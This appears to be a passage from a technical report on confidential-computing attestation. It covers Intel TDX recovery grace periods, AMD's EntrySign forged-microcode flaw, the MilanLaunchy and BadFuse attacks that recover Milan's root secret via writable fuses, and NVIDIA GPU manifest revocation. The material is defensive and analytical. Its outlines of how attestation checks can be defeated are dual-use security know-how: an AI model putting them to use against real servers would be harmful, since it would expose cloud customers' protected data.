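Recovery 19 did not affect the 4th-generation Xeon in the example, so the delay left the level from recovery 18 at the top of the default list, with the status "UpToDate", until 12 August 2026. A machine with versions 4, 3 and 5 would have passed, although it lacked the fixes from both recovery 20 and recovery 21. A verifier that requested early data would have rated the same machine, with the same signature and version numbers, "OutOfDate".

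Unlike the certification service, Trust Authority applies each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. An auditor who uses Trust Authority could therefore reject a machine that another auditor, running Intel's verification library with default data, accepts on the same day.

A verifier can also request data for a particular recovery by number. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post on Intel's customer forum, that this helps when a new recovery arrives during the 12-month wait for an earlier one. In February 2026, a company that had finished installing recovery 20 but not 21 could request the data for number 20. Checking against the early data would have marked its machines as out of date, and checking against the default data would not have shown whether they had recovery 20. The service accepts only numbers between the current default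 and the newest recovery.

The same post describes a service that returns the latest recovery numbers. The auditor can compare them with the number in the signed data behind an attestation result. This comparison is probably the simplest way to find out whether a verifier is using old data.

### Why relying parties wait

The main argument for a grace period is that many honest operators cannot update on the day of disclosure. If every relying party immediately rejected unpatched machines, companies that release keys only after successful attestation could lose access to their own data. Cloud customers might be unable to fix the problem themselves, since the provider controls the firmware. For SGX, Intel similarly warns that an immediate change of status could deny service to a large percentage of a relying party's users.

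van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.Fail, measured part of this delay. For six well-known SGX vulnerabilities, they recorded when six motherboard makers posted BIOS updates for their products. The makers had covered half of their product lines only about 52 days after publication of a vulnerability. The makers have reason to be careful, because a bad BIOS update can damage a motherboard.

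This figure measures when an update became available, not when anyone installed it. The researchers could not read BIOS versions remotely, but they suspected that many machines never received the updates, since owners often had to install them by hand. Cloud providers have staff to do this work, so their machines may be updated faster than home computers, but the providers too must wait for a BIOS from the server maker.

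One argument against grace periods is that publishing a flaw helps attackers. Operators need the details to judge how urgent a fix is, but attackers can read the same advisories and compare the old code with the new. In ordinary computing, a machine's owner normally wants the patch, but a TEE is meant to protect a customer from the machine's operator, who may have the most to gain from leaving a flaw open. A long grace period gives a dishonest operator more time to exploit the flaw while the machine still passes attestation.

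SGX.Fail describes two products affected by the delay. One was SECRET, a blockchain network worth about $150 million in October 2022, which used SGX to keep its users' transactions private. That August, researchers had published ÆPIC, a flaw that could expose secrets inside SGX enclaves, and Intel had not yet carried out a TCB recovery for it. SGX.Fail's researchers were therefore able to join the network with a vulnerable server, which received a copy of the network's master secret. They extracted it and could have decrypted private data across the whole network, though they tested this only on their own transactions.

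SECRET later rejected machines vulnerable to ÆPIC, but its design made the master secret hard to replace. Even if the secret were replaced, anyone who had copied the old one and the transactions encrypted under it could still decrypt them. This is the strongest argument against a long grace period for machines that hold lasting secrets.

PowerDVD, a program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, accepted machines even when Intel's service correctly reported that they were out of date. Otherwise, its users would have had to keep updating their BIOS to watch films. Researchers used keys from vulnerable machines to study the copy protection and eventually extracted the keys for decrypting discs. New reference data would not have helped, because PowerDVD was already ignoring Intel's reports.

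Intel has changed the length of the grace period over time. Its recovery for ÆPIC was due to start on 29 November 2022, almost four months after disclosure, and in January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops. Moghimi, later one of the TDX reviewers, disclosed the next major flaw, Downfall, on 8 August 2023. Downfall let an ordinary program on an unpatched machine steal other users' data, and it put SGX's sealing keys at risk. It affected many more processors than ÆPIC, including many Xeon models in cloud data centres.

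A week after Downfall was disclosed, Intel described a policy under which relying parties could get new data on the day of disclosure if they asked for it. Everyone else would normally receive it six to eight weeks later. On that schedule, verifiers using the default would have started rejecting machines without the Downfall fix between 19 September and 3 October 2023. But SGX.Fail found that motherboard makers needed about seven and a half weeks to provide updates for even half of their products. This helps explain why operators would want a longer delay, although 12 months is much longer than these figures alone would justify.

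### Choosing a grace period

The auditor does not have to accept Intel's default. Intel's documentation for Trust Authority gives sample policies based on a minimum date, a time limit or a list of advisories, and each has its own weaknesses.

The relying party can set a minimum date and accept any machine whose TCB level is at least that recent. This works well with a mixture of processors because, if a recovery changes nothing for a processor, Intel certifies its existing level again under the new date and the machine passes without an update. However, somebody has to move the minimum date forward after each recovery. Intel's sample policy has a minimum of 15 February 2023, which would now be far too old for most purposes.

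A time limit moves forward automatically. In Intel's example, a machine passes if it has the latest patches or if its TCB level is less than seven months old. (A comment in the sample code incorrectly describes both conditions as required.) The limit runs from the date of the machine's TCB level, not from the day Intel discloses a new flaw. Suppose a machine's level was dated 12 August 2025, when recovery 20 began. The seven months would end on 12 March 2026, so the operator would have had only 30 days to install recovery 21. If the two recoveries had been more than seven months apart, the machine would have failed on the first day. The length of the grace period therefore depends on the timing of the previous recovery, regardless of how serious the new flaw is.

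Naming advisories gives the relying party more control, because it can refuse machines affected by a particular advisory or accept only those whose outstanding advisories are on an approved list. But one advisory can cover several flaws. The auditor might decide that the debug-mode flaw in recovery 21 doesn't matter because the virtual machine does not allow migration, but accepting the advisory would also mean accepting its five other flaws, some of which could leak the TDX module's memory.

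The auditor would probably do best to request early data and write a separate exception for each recovery, with a fixed end date. Unlike the default data, early data would show the auditor "OutOfDate" immediately, so the auditor could decide how long to tolerate it. A flaw that exposes signing keys might justify no grace period, while one that only allows denial of service could wait for the provider's normal maintenance.

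Cloud providers can add another delay by postponing updates to the local cache from which verifiers often get their reference data. Intel describes this as a simple way to give operators more time. The data usually expires after 30 days, which limits the delay unless the verifier chooses to accept expired data. An auditor who relies on the provider's cache may therefore be applying a grace period that the provider chose.

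### When Intel's own data is wrong

A machine's status also depends on Intel entering the right requirements. In mid-May 2025, Intel published data for recovery 19 that was too strict for some processors. Operators could fix the flaw by loading microcode at run time, but Intel later explained that the data required a new BIOS for the best result. Intel planned to correct the data for the first group of processors on 8 August, almost three months later. After the correction, operators had to get new certificates, and anyone with cached data had to refresh it.

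This error affected only verifiers that had requested early data or specified recovery 19 by number, because the default was still an older recovery. A delay gives Intel time to correct mistakes before they reach most verifiers, but during those months these verifiers also accept machines with real flaws.

Intel's verification library also returns a list of advisories with a machine's status. Intel (2025) acknowledged that this list could omit advisories about the TDX module, though the status itself was correct. The problem was first found in recovery 18 and was still present in recovery 20. Intel worked around it by adding the missing advisories to another part of its data, but this did not help when only the TDX module was out of date, and in some other cases it produced duplicates. Intel fixed the library in version 1.24, released in late 2025.

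Recovery 21 changed only the TDX module, so it could have produced the case that the workaround missed. A verifier with an older library might have returned "OutOfDate" for an unpatched machine without naming the new advisory. The machine would then have passed both a policy that blocked named advisories and one that accepted only approved advisories, because the new advisory was missing from the verifier's list. An auditor who uses either kind of policy should therefore also check the status and keep the verification library up to date.

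### After recovery 21

On 11 August 2026, Intel disclosed more flaws affecting TDX. One advisory (Intel, 2026) covers three flaws in the TDX module, including an authentication error that could expose data and give an attacker greater privileges. The advisory applies to module versions up to 1.5.28 on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6 models with P-cores. Recovery 21 required older versions, so a machine running exactly those would need another update. Intel employees found all three flaws.

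The other advisory covers a flaw in Xeon 6 processors that Intel fixed with new microcode. Intel (2026) writes there that a TCB recovery "is planned" but gives no number or date for it. Intel used similar wording in an advisory for recovery 20, whose early data became available on the day of disclosure, so the phrase does not necessarily mean a long wait. The advisory for the TDX module does not mention a recovery.

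Until new reference data exists, a verifier cannot detect these flaws from Intel's list, even if it requests early data. A machine with the August flaws could still be rated "UpToDate" under recovery 21. The auditor would have to read the advisories and ask the provider which versions it has installed. If the fix raised a security version number, the auditor could also require that number in a separate policy without waiting for the next recovery.

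## What can be recovered when the code that checks updates is flawed?

All the fixes described so far relied on the processor checking updates correctly before installing them. Researchers have found flaws in that check on AMD servers. In a case known as EntrySign, processors accepted forged microcode, but AMD repaired the check on chips already in service. A flaw in the Milan generation's boot code is permanent because that code is read-only. AMD tried in 2021 to make any use of the flaw visible in attestation, but Shen and Qin reported in 2026 that an attacker can get around this.

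### How AMD processors came to accept forged microcode

Google researchers reported EntrySign to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD sent its customers a confidential fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. According to Google's advisory, quoted in Solar Designer's mailing-list post *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a host administrator could load malicious microcode and so compromise guests protected by SEV-SNP.

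AMD signs a short digest of each microcode patch. The processor computes the digest again from the patch it receives, and it also computes a digest of the public key that comes with the patch. With D as the digest function, it accepts patch P with public key k and signature s if

D(k) = the value stored in the processor, and

s is a valid signature on D(P) under k.

Both conditions are safe only if nobody can find two different inputs with the same digest. Cryptographic hash functions have this property, but AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code. CMAC lets people who share a secret key detect changes made by anyone without the key. But someone who has the key can construct a completely different input with the same output, according to an explanation from Google that Solar Designer quotes in a later post in the same thread.

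Every processor must contain the key to check patches, so a key extracted from one chip works against all chips that share it. Google's team noticed that an old Zen 1 processor used an example key printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. (AMD's server generations Naples, Rome, Milan, Genoa and Turin use the Zen 1 to Zen 5 designs, respectively.) The team could then forge both public keys and patches that passed the check.

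To demonstrate the flaw, Google changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. The changed instruction also marked the number as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it. An attacker could leave out that mark, and a guest might then generate predictable encryption keys. Google tested the demonstration on a Milan server processor and a Ryzen 9 laptop processor, and reported that it could craft malicious patches for Zen 1 through Zen 4.

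### Why new microcode could repair the check

According to AMD's bulletin, the flaw is in the patch loader in the processor's read-only memory. Nobody can rewrite that memory, but a microcode patch can override routines stored there, including the one that checks patches. AMD issued a patch that replaces the checking routine with one based on a secure hash function. Once this patch is running, the processor uses the new routine to check every later patch.

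Microcode patches disappear when the power goes off, so the processor always starts with the old loader, which would still accept a forged patch that arrived before the repair. AMD therefore combined the new microcode with an update for the secure processor. According to Google's write-up, this update puts the corrected routine in place before the main cores can try to install a tampered patch. The repair works because the secure processor is a separate component that starts before the main cores and did not share the flaw.

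The secure processor loads its firmware and the microcode from the BIOS image in the server's flash memory, so a full repair requires a new BIOS. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns administrators that operating-system updates alone cannot fully fix the problem.

Motherboard makers had the fix before the public knew of the flaw because they had to prepare these BIOS updates. One of them, ASUS, mentioned it in the notes for a new BIOS in January 2025. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, pointed this out on the mailing list 13 days before the planned disclosure, adding that the BIOS was then the only public source of the patch. Google held back the technical details until 5 March to give users of confidential computing time to re-establish trust in their machines.

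Another subscriber asked whether installing an older version would undo the fix, and Ormandy wasn't sure yet. On Milan it probably would, since the faulty loader is still in the chip and Shen and Qin found that nothing prevents an operator from going back to an old bootloader. However, the operator should not be able to hide the return to old firmware from a guest.

### How a guest confirms the repair

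AMD says some platforms needed new SEV firmware before they could attest to the repair. It does not say why, but the microcode number alone would be weak evidence of the repair, because someone who can forge a patch can presumably give it any number. The SEV firmware's version is better evidence. On Milan, AMD's fix includes SNP firmware version 24, and version 23 cannot sign as version 24, whatever microcode the main cores are running.

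A guest can therefore request an attestation report and compare its TCB version with AMD's minimum values. The microcode values below are the last byte of each revision number, because the Milan server in the Red Hat ticket reported its microcode version that way.

| Processors | SEV firmware | Minimum SNP version | Minimum microcode value | Release to server makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 1.55.29 | 24 | 219 | 13 December 2024 |
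| Milan-X | 1.55.29 | 24 | 68 | 13 December 2024 |
| Genoa | 1.55.40 | 23 | 84 | 16 December 2024 |
| Genoa-X | 1.55.40 | 23 | 79 | 16 December 2024 |
| Bergamo and Siena | 1.55.40 | 23 | 25 | 16 December 2024 |
| Turin | 1.55.59 | Not listed | 71 | Planned for April 2025 |

The auditor needs a separate rule for each processor model. SNP version 23 includes the fix on Genoa but not on Milan, and requiring microcode version 219 or higher would reject a correctly repaired Genoa server.

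The auditor also has to enforce both minimums. The server in Red Hat's ticket was missing the microcode update, which was half of the EntrySign repair, so its main cores still had the faulty check.

AMD tells operators to install the new BIOS and reboot, but the operating system can also load SEV firmware on a machine with an old BIOS. AMD does not explain in its bulletin whether the firmware could detect forged microcode that was already running. If it could not, the microcode number in an attestation report might be false. The auditor could also ask the provider for the BIOS version, but the answer would not carry a hardware signature.

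Naples and Rome servers can get the repair but cannot prove in this way that they have it, because they do not support SEV-SNP. Customers with Turin servers, which use Zen 5, learned of the problem late because Google's advisory covered only Zen 1 to Zen 4 and AMD did not add Zen 5 to its bulletin until 7 April 2025, two months after the first disclosure.

The minimum values will also need to rise again. In an August 2025 bulletin on its embedded processors, AMD (2025) disclosed a separate flaw in microcode loading that could again let an administrator install malicious patches.

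### Machines that keep the old BIOS

If an operator skips the BIOS update, the machine misses the EntrySign repair and all later microcode fixes, including those for unrelated flaws. Ubuntu explains that newer microcode has a new signature format, which a machine with an old BIOS cannot verify. The last microcode release that works on such machines dates from 27 October 2025, so the auditor will see that their microcode number has stopped rising.

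Recent Linux kernels can recognise an old BIOS and load the newest microcode compatible with it. On an older kernel, trying to load the new format may cause an error or return the machine to the microcode in its BIOS, which may be much older. Ubuntu therefore holds back the newer microcode from any release whose kernel lacks this feature. In April 2026 only Ubuntu 26.04 had both the kernel and the microcode, and work on earlier releases was still under way.

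Since version 6.14, Linux has also checked that microcode has a known SHA-256 checksum before loading it. This can protect an honest operator against a forged patch in an update package, but it can't protect a confidential guest from a dishonest operator, who can run a modified kernel without the check.

### The flaw in Milan's boot code

In November 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw (CVE-2021-26315) in the boot code of Milan's secure processor. AMD used to encrypt some of the firmware that this code loads. The boot code checked AMD's signature on the encrypted image, then decrypted the image and ran the result without checking it. A valid signature therefore did not reliably identify the code that would run, because that code also depended on the decryption key.

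AMD authenticated the data that determined this decryption key, but it used a symmetric key that is identical on every Milan chip. Anyone who extracts that key from one chip can pass the check on all of them. EntrySign involved much the same mistake, because there too AMD relied on a secret that it had put into every chip it sold.

Shen and Qin describe the first successful exploit of the flaw, which they call MilanLaunchy. They ran their own code on the secure processor while the server's operating system still started normally. They also compared the boot process across generations. Zen 1 avoids the flaw because AMD's signature covers the decrypted code, and Zen 4 and Zen 5 avoid it by checking the decrypted code against a hash in the signed header.

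AMD could not repair the check as it had with EntrySign, because nothing on the chip runs before the boot code. It also could not prevent operators from reinstalling the vulnerable firmware. Shen and Qin found that AMD instead stopped distributing encrypted firmware, starting with the package MilanPI 1.0.0.3, and raised the bootloader's version number.

This worked because of the chain of secrets that starts from the root secret R. An attacker who reinstalls the vulnerable bootloader and exploits the flaw gets only the secrets for that version and earlier ones, so a relying party that requires the newer version will reject every report the attacker can produce.

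Public records differ slightly on which package first contained the fix. CIRCL's *cve-2021-26315* (2021), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists all packages before MilanPI 1.0.0.4 as affected, while AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) gives 1.0.0.3 as the first safe package. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who already requires the EntrySign fix, which arrived in a much later package.

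This remedy does little for people who don't check attestation reports. Some server makers use AMD's Platform Secure Boot to make a processor accept only their own signed BIOS. MilanLaunchy can bypass this, so someone could tamper with a server before it reaches its buyer. The Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same boot code and no version-dependent signing keys. AMD extended the embargo on MilanLaunchy to 12 May 2026 because of these processors and advises their owners to protect the flash memory against unauthorised changes.

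### A secret that could be written but not read

AMD's remedy depends on R staying secret. Shen and Qin tested this on Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors in a Tyan server board. They found that the boot code's lock on R's fuses blocks reads but not writes. The bootloader's function for setting fuses, which AMD intended for server makers who enable Platform Secure Boot, could also reach the fuses that hold secrets. Shen and Qin could not determine whether the hardware has no write protection on those fuses or AMD ships the chips with it turned off.

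Write access undermined the protection in two independent ways. One uses an undocumented space in the fuses for the hash of an alternative root public key. If that space is not empty, the boot code trusts the alternative key instead of AMD's. Whoever holds the matching private key can then sign firmware as version 255, and the secret for version 255 is R itself.

The fuses that hold R were also exposed. Changing R changes all the keys derived from it, so someone who can write to the fuses and observe those keys can work out what R was. AMD had designed error correction and a checksum for R, which would have restricted such changes, but had not turned them on.

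Shen and Qin call these two attacks BadFuse. Either one gave them R, and with it the signing keys for every firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. The auditor's minimum version then gives no assurance about that chip. AMD cannot fix this by raising the version number again, because the key for any new version also comes from R.

The physical attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* had reached the same result in 2021 by briefly disturbing the secure processor's supply voltage. According to Shen and Qin, it exposed the fixed keys or root secrets of processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3. AMD considers physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

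BadFuse is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the attacker needs only administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite its flash memory. An administrator can often rewrite the flash remotely through the server's management controller, so an intruder who took over a provider's management systems could attack many servers without visiting any of them. If the auditor distrusts the provider itself, avoiding physical access mostly just makes the attack less expensive, since the provider's staff could always open the servers.

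A stolen R may also affect other machines if the cloud provider signs reports with a shared VLEK. According to Shen and Qin, the encrypted delivery of a VLEK to each chip relies on the VCEK and inherits its security guarantees. An attacker with R from a single Milan server would therefore seem able to obtain the provider's shared key and any replacement the provider loaded onto that server. The researchers did not test this.

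### Does AMD's reply hold up?

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert did not think any action was necessary. AMD reasoned that an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's public brief of 12 May describes MilanLaunchy as a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021, and does not mention the fuses.

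The researchers confirmed the dependency, but it does not rule out the attack, because attackers can still use the 2021 flaw. Milan still accepts the vulnerable firmware, and under SEV-SNP's threat model the operator who chooses the firmware may be the attacker. AMD is right that MilanLaunchy is impossible on modern firmware, but that does not stop anyone from installing old firmware. The 2021 remedy made this acceptable only because old firmware received old keys. BadFuse removes that protection, so the 2021 remedy does not give AMD a reason to ignore BadFuse.

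AMD may be able to do little for these chips in software. Even if new firmware blocked writes to the secret fuses, an attacker could still load firmware that allows them. But AMD could warn customers that an attestation report from a Milan processor no longer proves its firmware version when the operator is hostile, and it could state which later processors lock these fuses.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes issues besides MilanLaunchy that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the secure processor in several generations, including Milan. AMD released mitigations in December 2025 as an extra precaution, and machines with these mitigations set a bit in the platform information. Unless the update also raises a version number, firmware without the fix has the same signing key, and an attacker who controls that firmware could set the bit too. Nobody appears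 to have combined these issues with BadFuse.

The situation is less clear for later generations. MilanLaunchy should not work on Genoa or Turin, because their boot code checks the decrypted firmware. However, on the day it published the MilanLaunchy brief, AMD (2026) disclosed another flaw, CVE-2025-61972, reported by researchers at ETH Zurich, that could let a host administrator run code on the secure processor. AMD's list of affected server processors does not include Milan, but it does include the EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which cover Genoa and Turin. AMD had released fixes to server makers in November and December 2025.

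If the newer chips also leave their secret fuses writable, this flaw might provide the first step that AMD says BadFuse needs. Shen and Qin tested the fuses only on Milan, and AMD's reply does not cover the newer chips, so the auditor can't assume that Genoa and Turin are either broken or safe. AMD has also made the fix for CVE-2025-61972 harder to check by removing the TCB values from the bulletin on 24 September 2026. A relying party can no longer look up there which version numbers to require.

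### What could still be done about Milan

Shen and Qin propose several measures, most of which can help only future chips. AMD could remove the alternative root key, or derive the signing secrets partly from the root public key, so that firmware signed under a different key would receive different secrets. Deriving the secrets from the firmware's contents, as in DICE, would have a similar effect. These changes would not protect R's own fuses, so the researchers recommend dedicated write protection for the fuses, or mandatory error correction and checksums. They also call for rigorous audits of the boot code.

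AMD might be able to partly protect Milan chips already in service with an update that sets some of their fuses. The researchers' map of these fuses includes bits that turn on the error correction and checksum for R, and others that revoke the alternative root key. These fuses can apparently still be written. The researchers did not test such an update, and it would not help a chip whose secret somebody had already copied. It would also be hard to prove remotely that the update came in time, because anyone with R can forge the proof.

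AMD could stop issuing certificates for a chip once it learned that someone had extracted the chip's secret, but it would rarely learn this because reports signed with a copied key look genuine. Both BadFuse methods permanently change fuses, so a trusted technician with access to the chip might find traces of them, but a remote verifier cannot. To be safe, AMD would have to revoke the whole Milan generation, for which it was still issuing security updates in December 2025.

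After the 2021 voltage attack, TechRadar Pro's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* reported a workaround in which the cloud provider checks each attestation key against its own list of trusted keys. Buhren, one of the researchers behind the attack, confirmed that the workaround was effective but stressed that it did not mitigate the original attack and that customers would have to trust their provider. Such a list can stop an outsider from using another chip's key to impersonate the provider's servers, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects the provider, because the provider controls the list.

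The auditor could instead keep an independent list of chips and require a report from a different listed chip for each machine. To fake a thousand machines, a provider would then need the root secrets of a thousand listed chips. A determined provider might still manage this, because BadFuse requires no physical work. If the provider itself is under suspicion, the auditor should probably stop accepting Milan reports as proof and ask for newer processors, though nobody has published a test of their fuses.

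### Root keys from an older Intel chip

Intel has faced a similar claim about secrets in fuses. On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted two SGX root keys from an Intel processor: the root provisioning key, on which SGX attestation depends, and the root sealing key. heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports Intel's response that the processor was a cheap Celeron discontinued several years earlier, that Ermolov had physical access to it, and that he used flaws for which patches had been available since 2017.

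The last point has the same weakness as AMD's reply, since an owner who wants the keys can choose not to install the patches. Lauverjat gives a stronger reason for calm in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* Ermolov had obtained the root keys only in encrypted form. Flawed microcode had failed to clear them properly, but Intel encrypts them under a 128-bit wrapping key built into the processor's circuitry, which Ermolov did not have. Lauverjat writes that Ermolov and Intel agree on this. Lauverjat's employer, Mithril Security, built a product on SGX and so has an interest in its reputation, but that agreement makes his account more credible.

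Intel's recommended measures can prevent further key extraction but cannot undo past extractions, because nobody can replace keys held in fuses. Security on these chips now depends only on the wrapping key, which all chips made from the same production mask share. Anyone who obtained it could decrypt the root keys extracted from any of them and then forge attestations. Lauverjat considers a hardware attack on the wrapping key very expensive and a future software flaw the more realistic danger. Intel's extra layer of encryption still gave it more protection than AMD had on Milan, where the researchers recovered R in usable form.

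Only two of the affected processor families, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, support SGX, and Intel has discontinued both. TDX is not affected. Lauverjat expects that if the keys became usable, Intel would revoke these processors and relying parties would automatically reject their reports. This assumes that relying parties fetch current data and act on it, which PowerDVD did not do. A cautious relying party could block these processors now and lose almost nothing, because confidential computing services are unlikely to run on old Celerons.

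The table sets out what a verifier can do in each case.

| Location of flaw | Fixable on chips in service? | Can a report prove the fix? | What a verifier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode signature check, Zen 1 to Zen 5 (EntrySign) | Yes, with new microcode delivered in a BIOS update | Yes with SEV-SNP, though AMD leaves open how late-loaded firmware detects forged microcode; no on Naples and Rome | Require AMD's minimum SNP firmware and microcode versions for the exact model |
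| Firmware decryption in Milan's boot code (MilanLaunchy) | No, but newer firmware has different signing keys | Only while the chip's root secret is safe | Require a bootloader version above the vulnerable one |
| Writable secret fuses, demonstrated on Milan (BadFuse) | AMD has offered no fix; setting protective fuses might help but is untested | No, because anyone with the root secret can sign for any version | Reject Milan where the operator is a suspect; ask AMD about later generations |
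| Boot-code signature check under voltage disturbance, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | No | No | Keep a list of expected chips and rely on physical security |
| Encrypted SGX root keys, Gemini Lake | Further extraction yes; keys already copied no | No report can prove that nobody copied the keys earlier | Block these processors |

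## How do AI accelerators report and replace vulnerable firmware?

The AI model that the auditor wants to know about runs mostly on accelerators, which have their own firmware, keys and flaws. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which began with the H100. NVIDIA handles versions differently from Intel and AMD. It publishes the exact measurements of each firmware release and withdraws a bad release by revoking a certificate.

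### How a GPU starts and attests

NVIDIA keeps many details of this process private. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from patents, open driver code and messages that they intercepted on an H100. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives NVIDIA's own outline. Together they describe roughly this sequence:

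1. The cloud provider turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The reset wipes the GPU's memory, and a firewall then stops the host from reading that memory.
2. A small security processor on the GPU starts from read-only code, the on-chip root of trust. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's firmware. On some boards a separate chip checks it as well.
3. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside a confidential virtual machine on the host, sends the GPU more signed firmware. The security processor checks the first part, and that part checks the rest.
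4. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. They need encryption because the provider can watch or alter traffic on the connection between them.
5. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks NVIDIA's status service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
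6. The GPU signs a report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of its driver and VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board).
7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifest for each of those two versions. It checks the manifests' signatures and revocation status, then compares their measurements with the GPU's.
8. If everything matches, the user marks the GPU as ready. Until then the driver refuses to give it any work.

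The customer can run the verifier inside the virtual machine or use NVIDIA's remote service. A customer who uses another company's service still depends on NVIDIA. Intel says its Trust Authority service gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA even when it runs a local GPU verifier.

The name "driver manifest" is a little misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that GPU attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, not the driver program. The auditor has to check that program through the processor's attestation of the guest image.

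This division also affects who can install a fix. The provider controls the VBIOS, but the AI company can replace the driver and its bundled GPU firmware by building a new guest image. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the metadata readable. A hostile host can track the commands and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too. Since both ends of that channel run software from the driver package, the AI company could probably install such a fix without waiting for the provider.

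Installing a new driver interrupts the GPU's work. According to Nertney, the GPU must go through a reset that wipes its memory before it can start a second secure session, so a training job would have to resume from a saved copy.

### How NVIDIA withdraws a version

Each manifest comes with its own certificate chain. NVIDIA withdraws a version by revoking a certificate in that chain, which doesn't require changing the GPU or the manifest. Verifiers see the revocation when they next check the status service.

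According to Nertney, if a manifest has been revoked, NVIDIA's remote service fails the attestation with the message "RIM Bundle is revoked". NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that the driver or VBIOS is then "no longer usable" and that the user must switch to an unrevoked version. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate in the GPU's own chain, the guide recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

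NVIDIA also has a milder status, called CERTHOLD or CERT_HOLD. In certificate systems generally, a hold is a temporary revocation that the issuer can lift. Nexus, a company that makes certificate software, notes that a status service returns "revoked" both for certificates on hold and for those revoked permanently.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a manifest status for each combination of driver and VBIOS, so NVIDIA can put one release on hold while leaving others valid. A hold could give customers time to move to a fixed version before a full revocation, or it could be a precaution while NVIDIA investigates a suspected flaw. The auditor would need to check NVIDIA's explanation for that release to know the reason.

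The format of the results determines what a verifier sees. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines three versions, and the table compares versions 2.0 and 3.0.

| Manifest status | Result in version 2.0 | Result in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Certificate check is true | Certificate status "valid", with its expiry date |
| On hold | Certificate check should be false, since it requires an unrevoked certificate; a warning appears | Certificate status "revoked", with the reason; a warning appears |
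| Fully revoked | Certificate check is false | Certificate status "revoked", with the reason |

Both versions also give an overall pass or fail, but the definitions do not specify which one a hold produces. An auditor who reads only the overall result could miss a hold, or reject a machine without learning that the problem may be temporary. An auditor would be safer reading the warning and the revocation reason, and deciding in advance how long to accept a version on hold.

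A dishonest provider might try to hide a revocation by replaying an old answer from the status service. To prevent this, the verifier includes a nonce in its request, and version 3.0 records whether the answer contained the same nonce. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA offers a local cache of manifests and certificate status, described in its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A cached answer can't contain a newly chosen nonce, so the auditor would have to rely on the answer's date. Nertney acknowledges that local data can be out of date.

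Revocation also has no effect on a GPU that has already passed attestation and is still running. The auditor will notice the revocation only when the GPU attests again, which is one reason to follow NVIDIA's advice to attest regularly.

### Exact measurements compared with version numbers

When Intel publishes a new trusted computing base (TCB) level, older levels become out of date. An NVIDIA verifier instead looks up the manifest for the version the GPU reports, so an old release keeps passing attestation until NVIDIA revokes its manifest.

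| Event | Intel or AMD version numbers | NVIDIA manifests |
|---|---|---|
| The maker releases a security fix | Older versions fail once the verifier uses the new minimum | Older versions pass until NVIDIA revokes their manifests or the relying party sets its own minimum |
| The maker releases a build with no security fix | It passes without new reference values | It fails until NVIDIA publishes a manifest |
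| Two builds have the same security version number | The number does not tell them apart | Their measurements differ |
| A repair changes the chip's fuses | The version number stays the same | The GPU can fail attestation |

NVIDIA's method gives more detail about what is running, but it relies on NVIDIA to withdraw each vulnerable version. Once NVIDIA revokes a version, the revocation reaches verifiers that check the status service with a much shorter delay than the 12 months in Intel's default data.

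Old manifests can stay in the list for a long time. A wiki page from the IETF, the internet standards body, has an extract from NVIDIA's manifest service in April 2025. The extract includes driver 535.104.05, although NVIDIA had already moved on to the 550 and 570 series. The entry doesn't prove that the driver still passed attestation, because NVIDIA could have revoked its certificate without removing the manifest.

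An auditor who wants to accept only recent firmware has to set a minimum version for both the driver and the VBIOS, whose versions appear in the attestation results. VBIOS versions contain hexadecimal numbers, such as 96.00.D9, so a program that reads them as decimals could compare them wrongly. The minimum also depends on the product. In its release notes for August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) requires at least 96.00.D9 for the H100 but only 96.00.5E for the H800, a related Hopper model.

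Even when the measurements match, an auditor has to rely on NVIDIA's account of what a listed build does, because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of most GPU firmware. CENSUS, a security company, tested H100 GPUs with Intel TDX on Google's cloud. It found that the core attestation process worked as expected, but reported that outsiders could not independently verify the firmware components on which trust depends.

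### Does the signing key change with the firmware?

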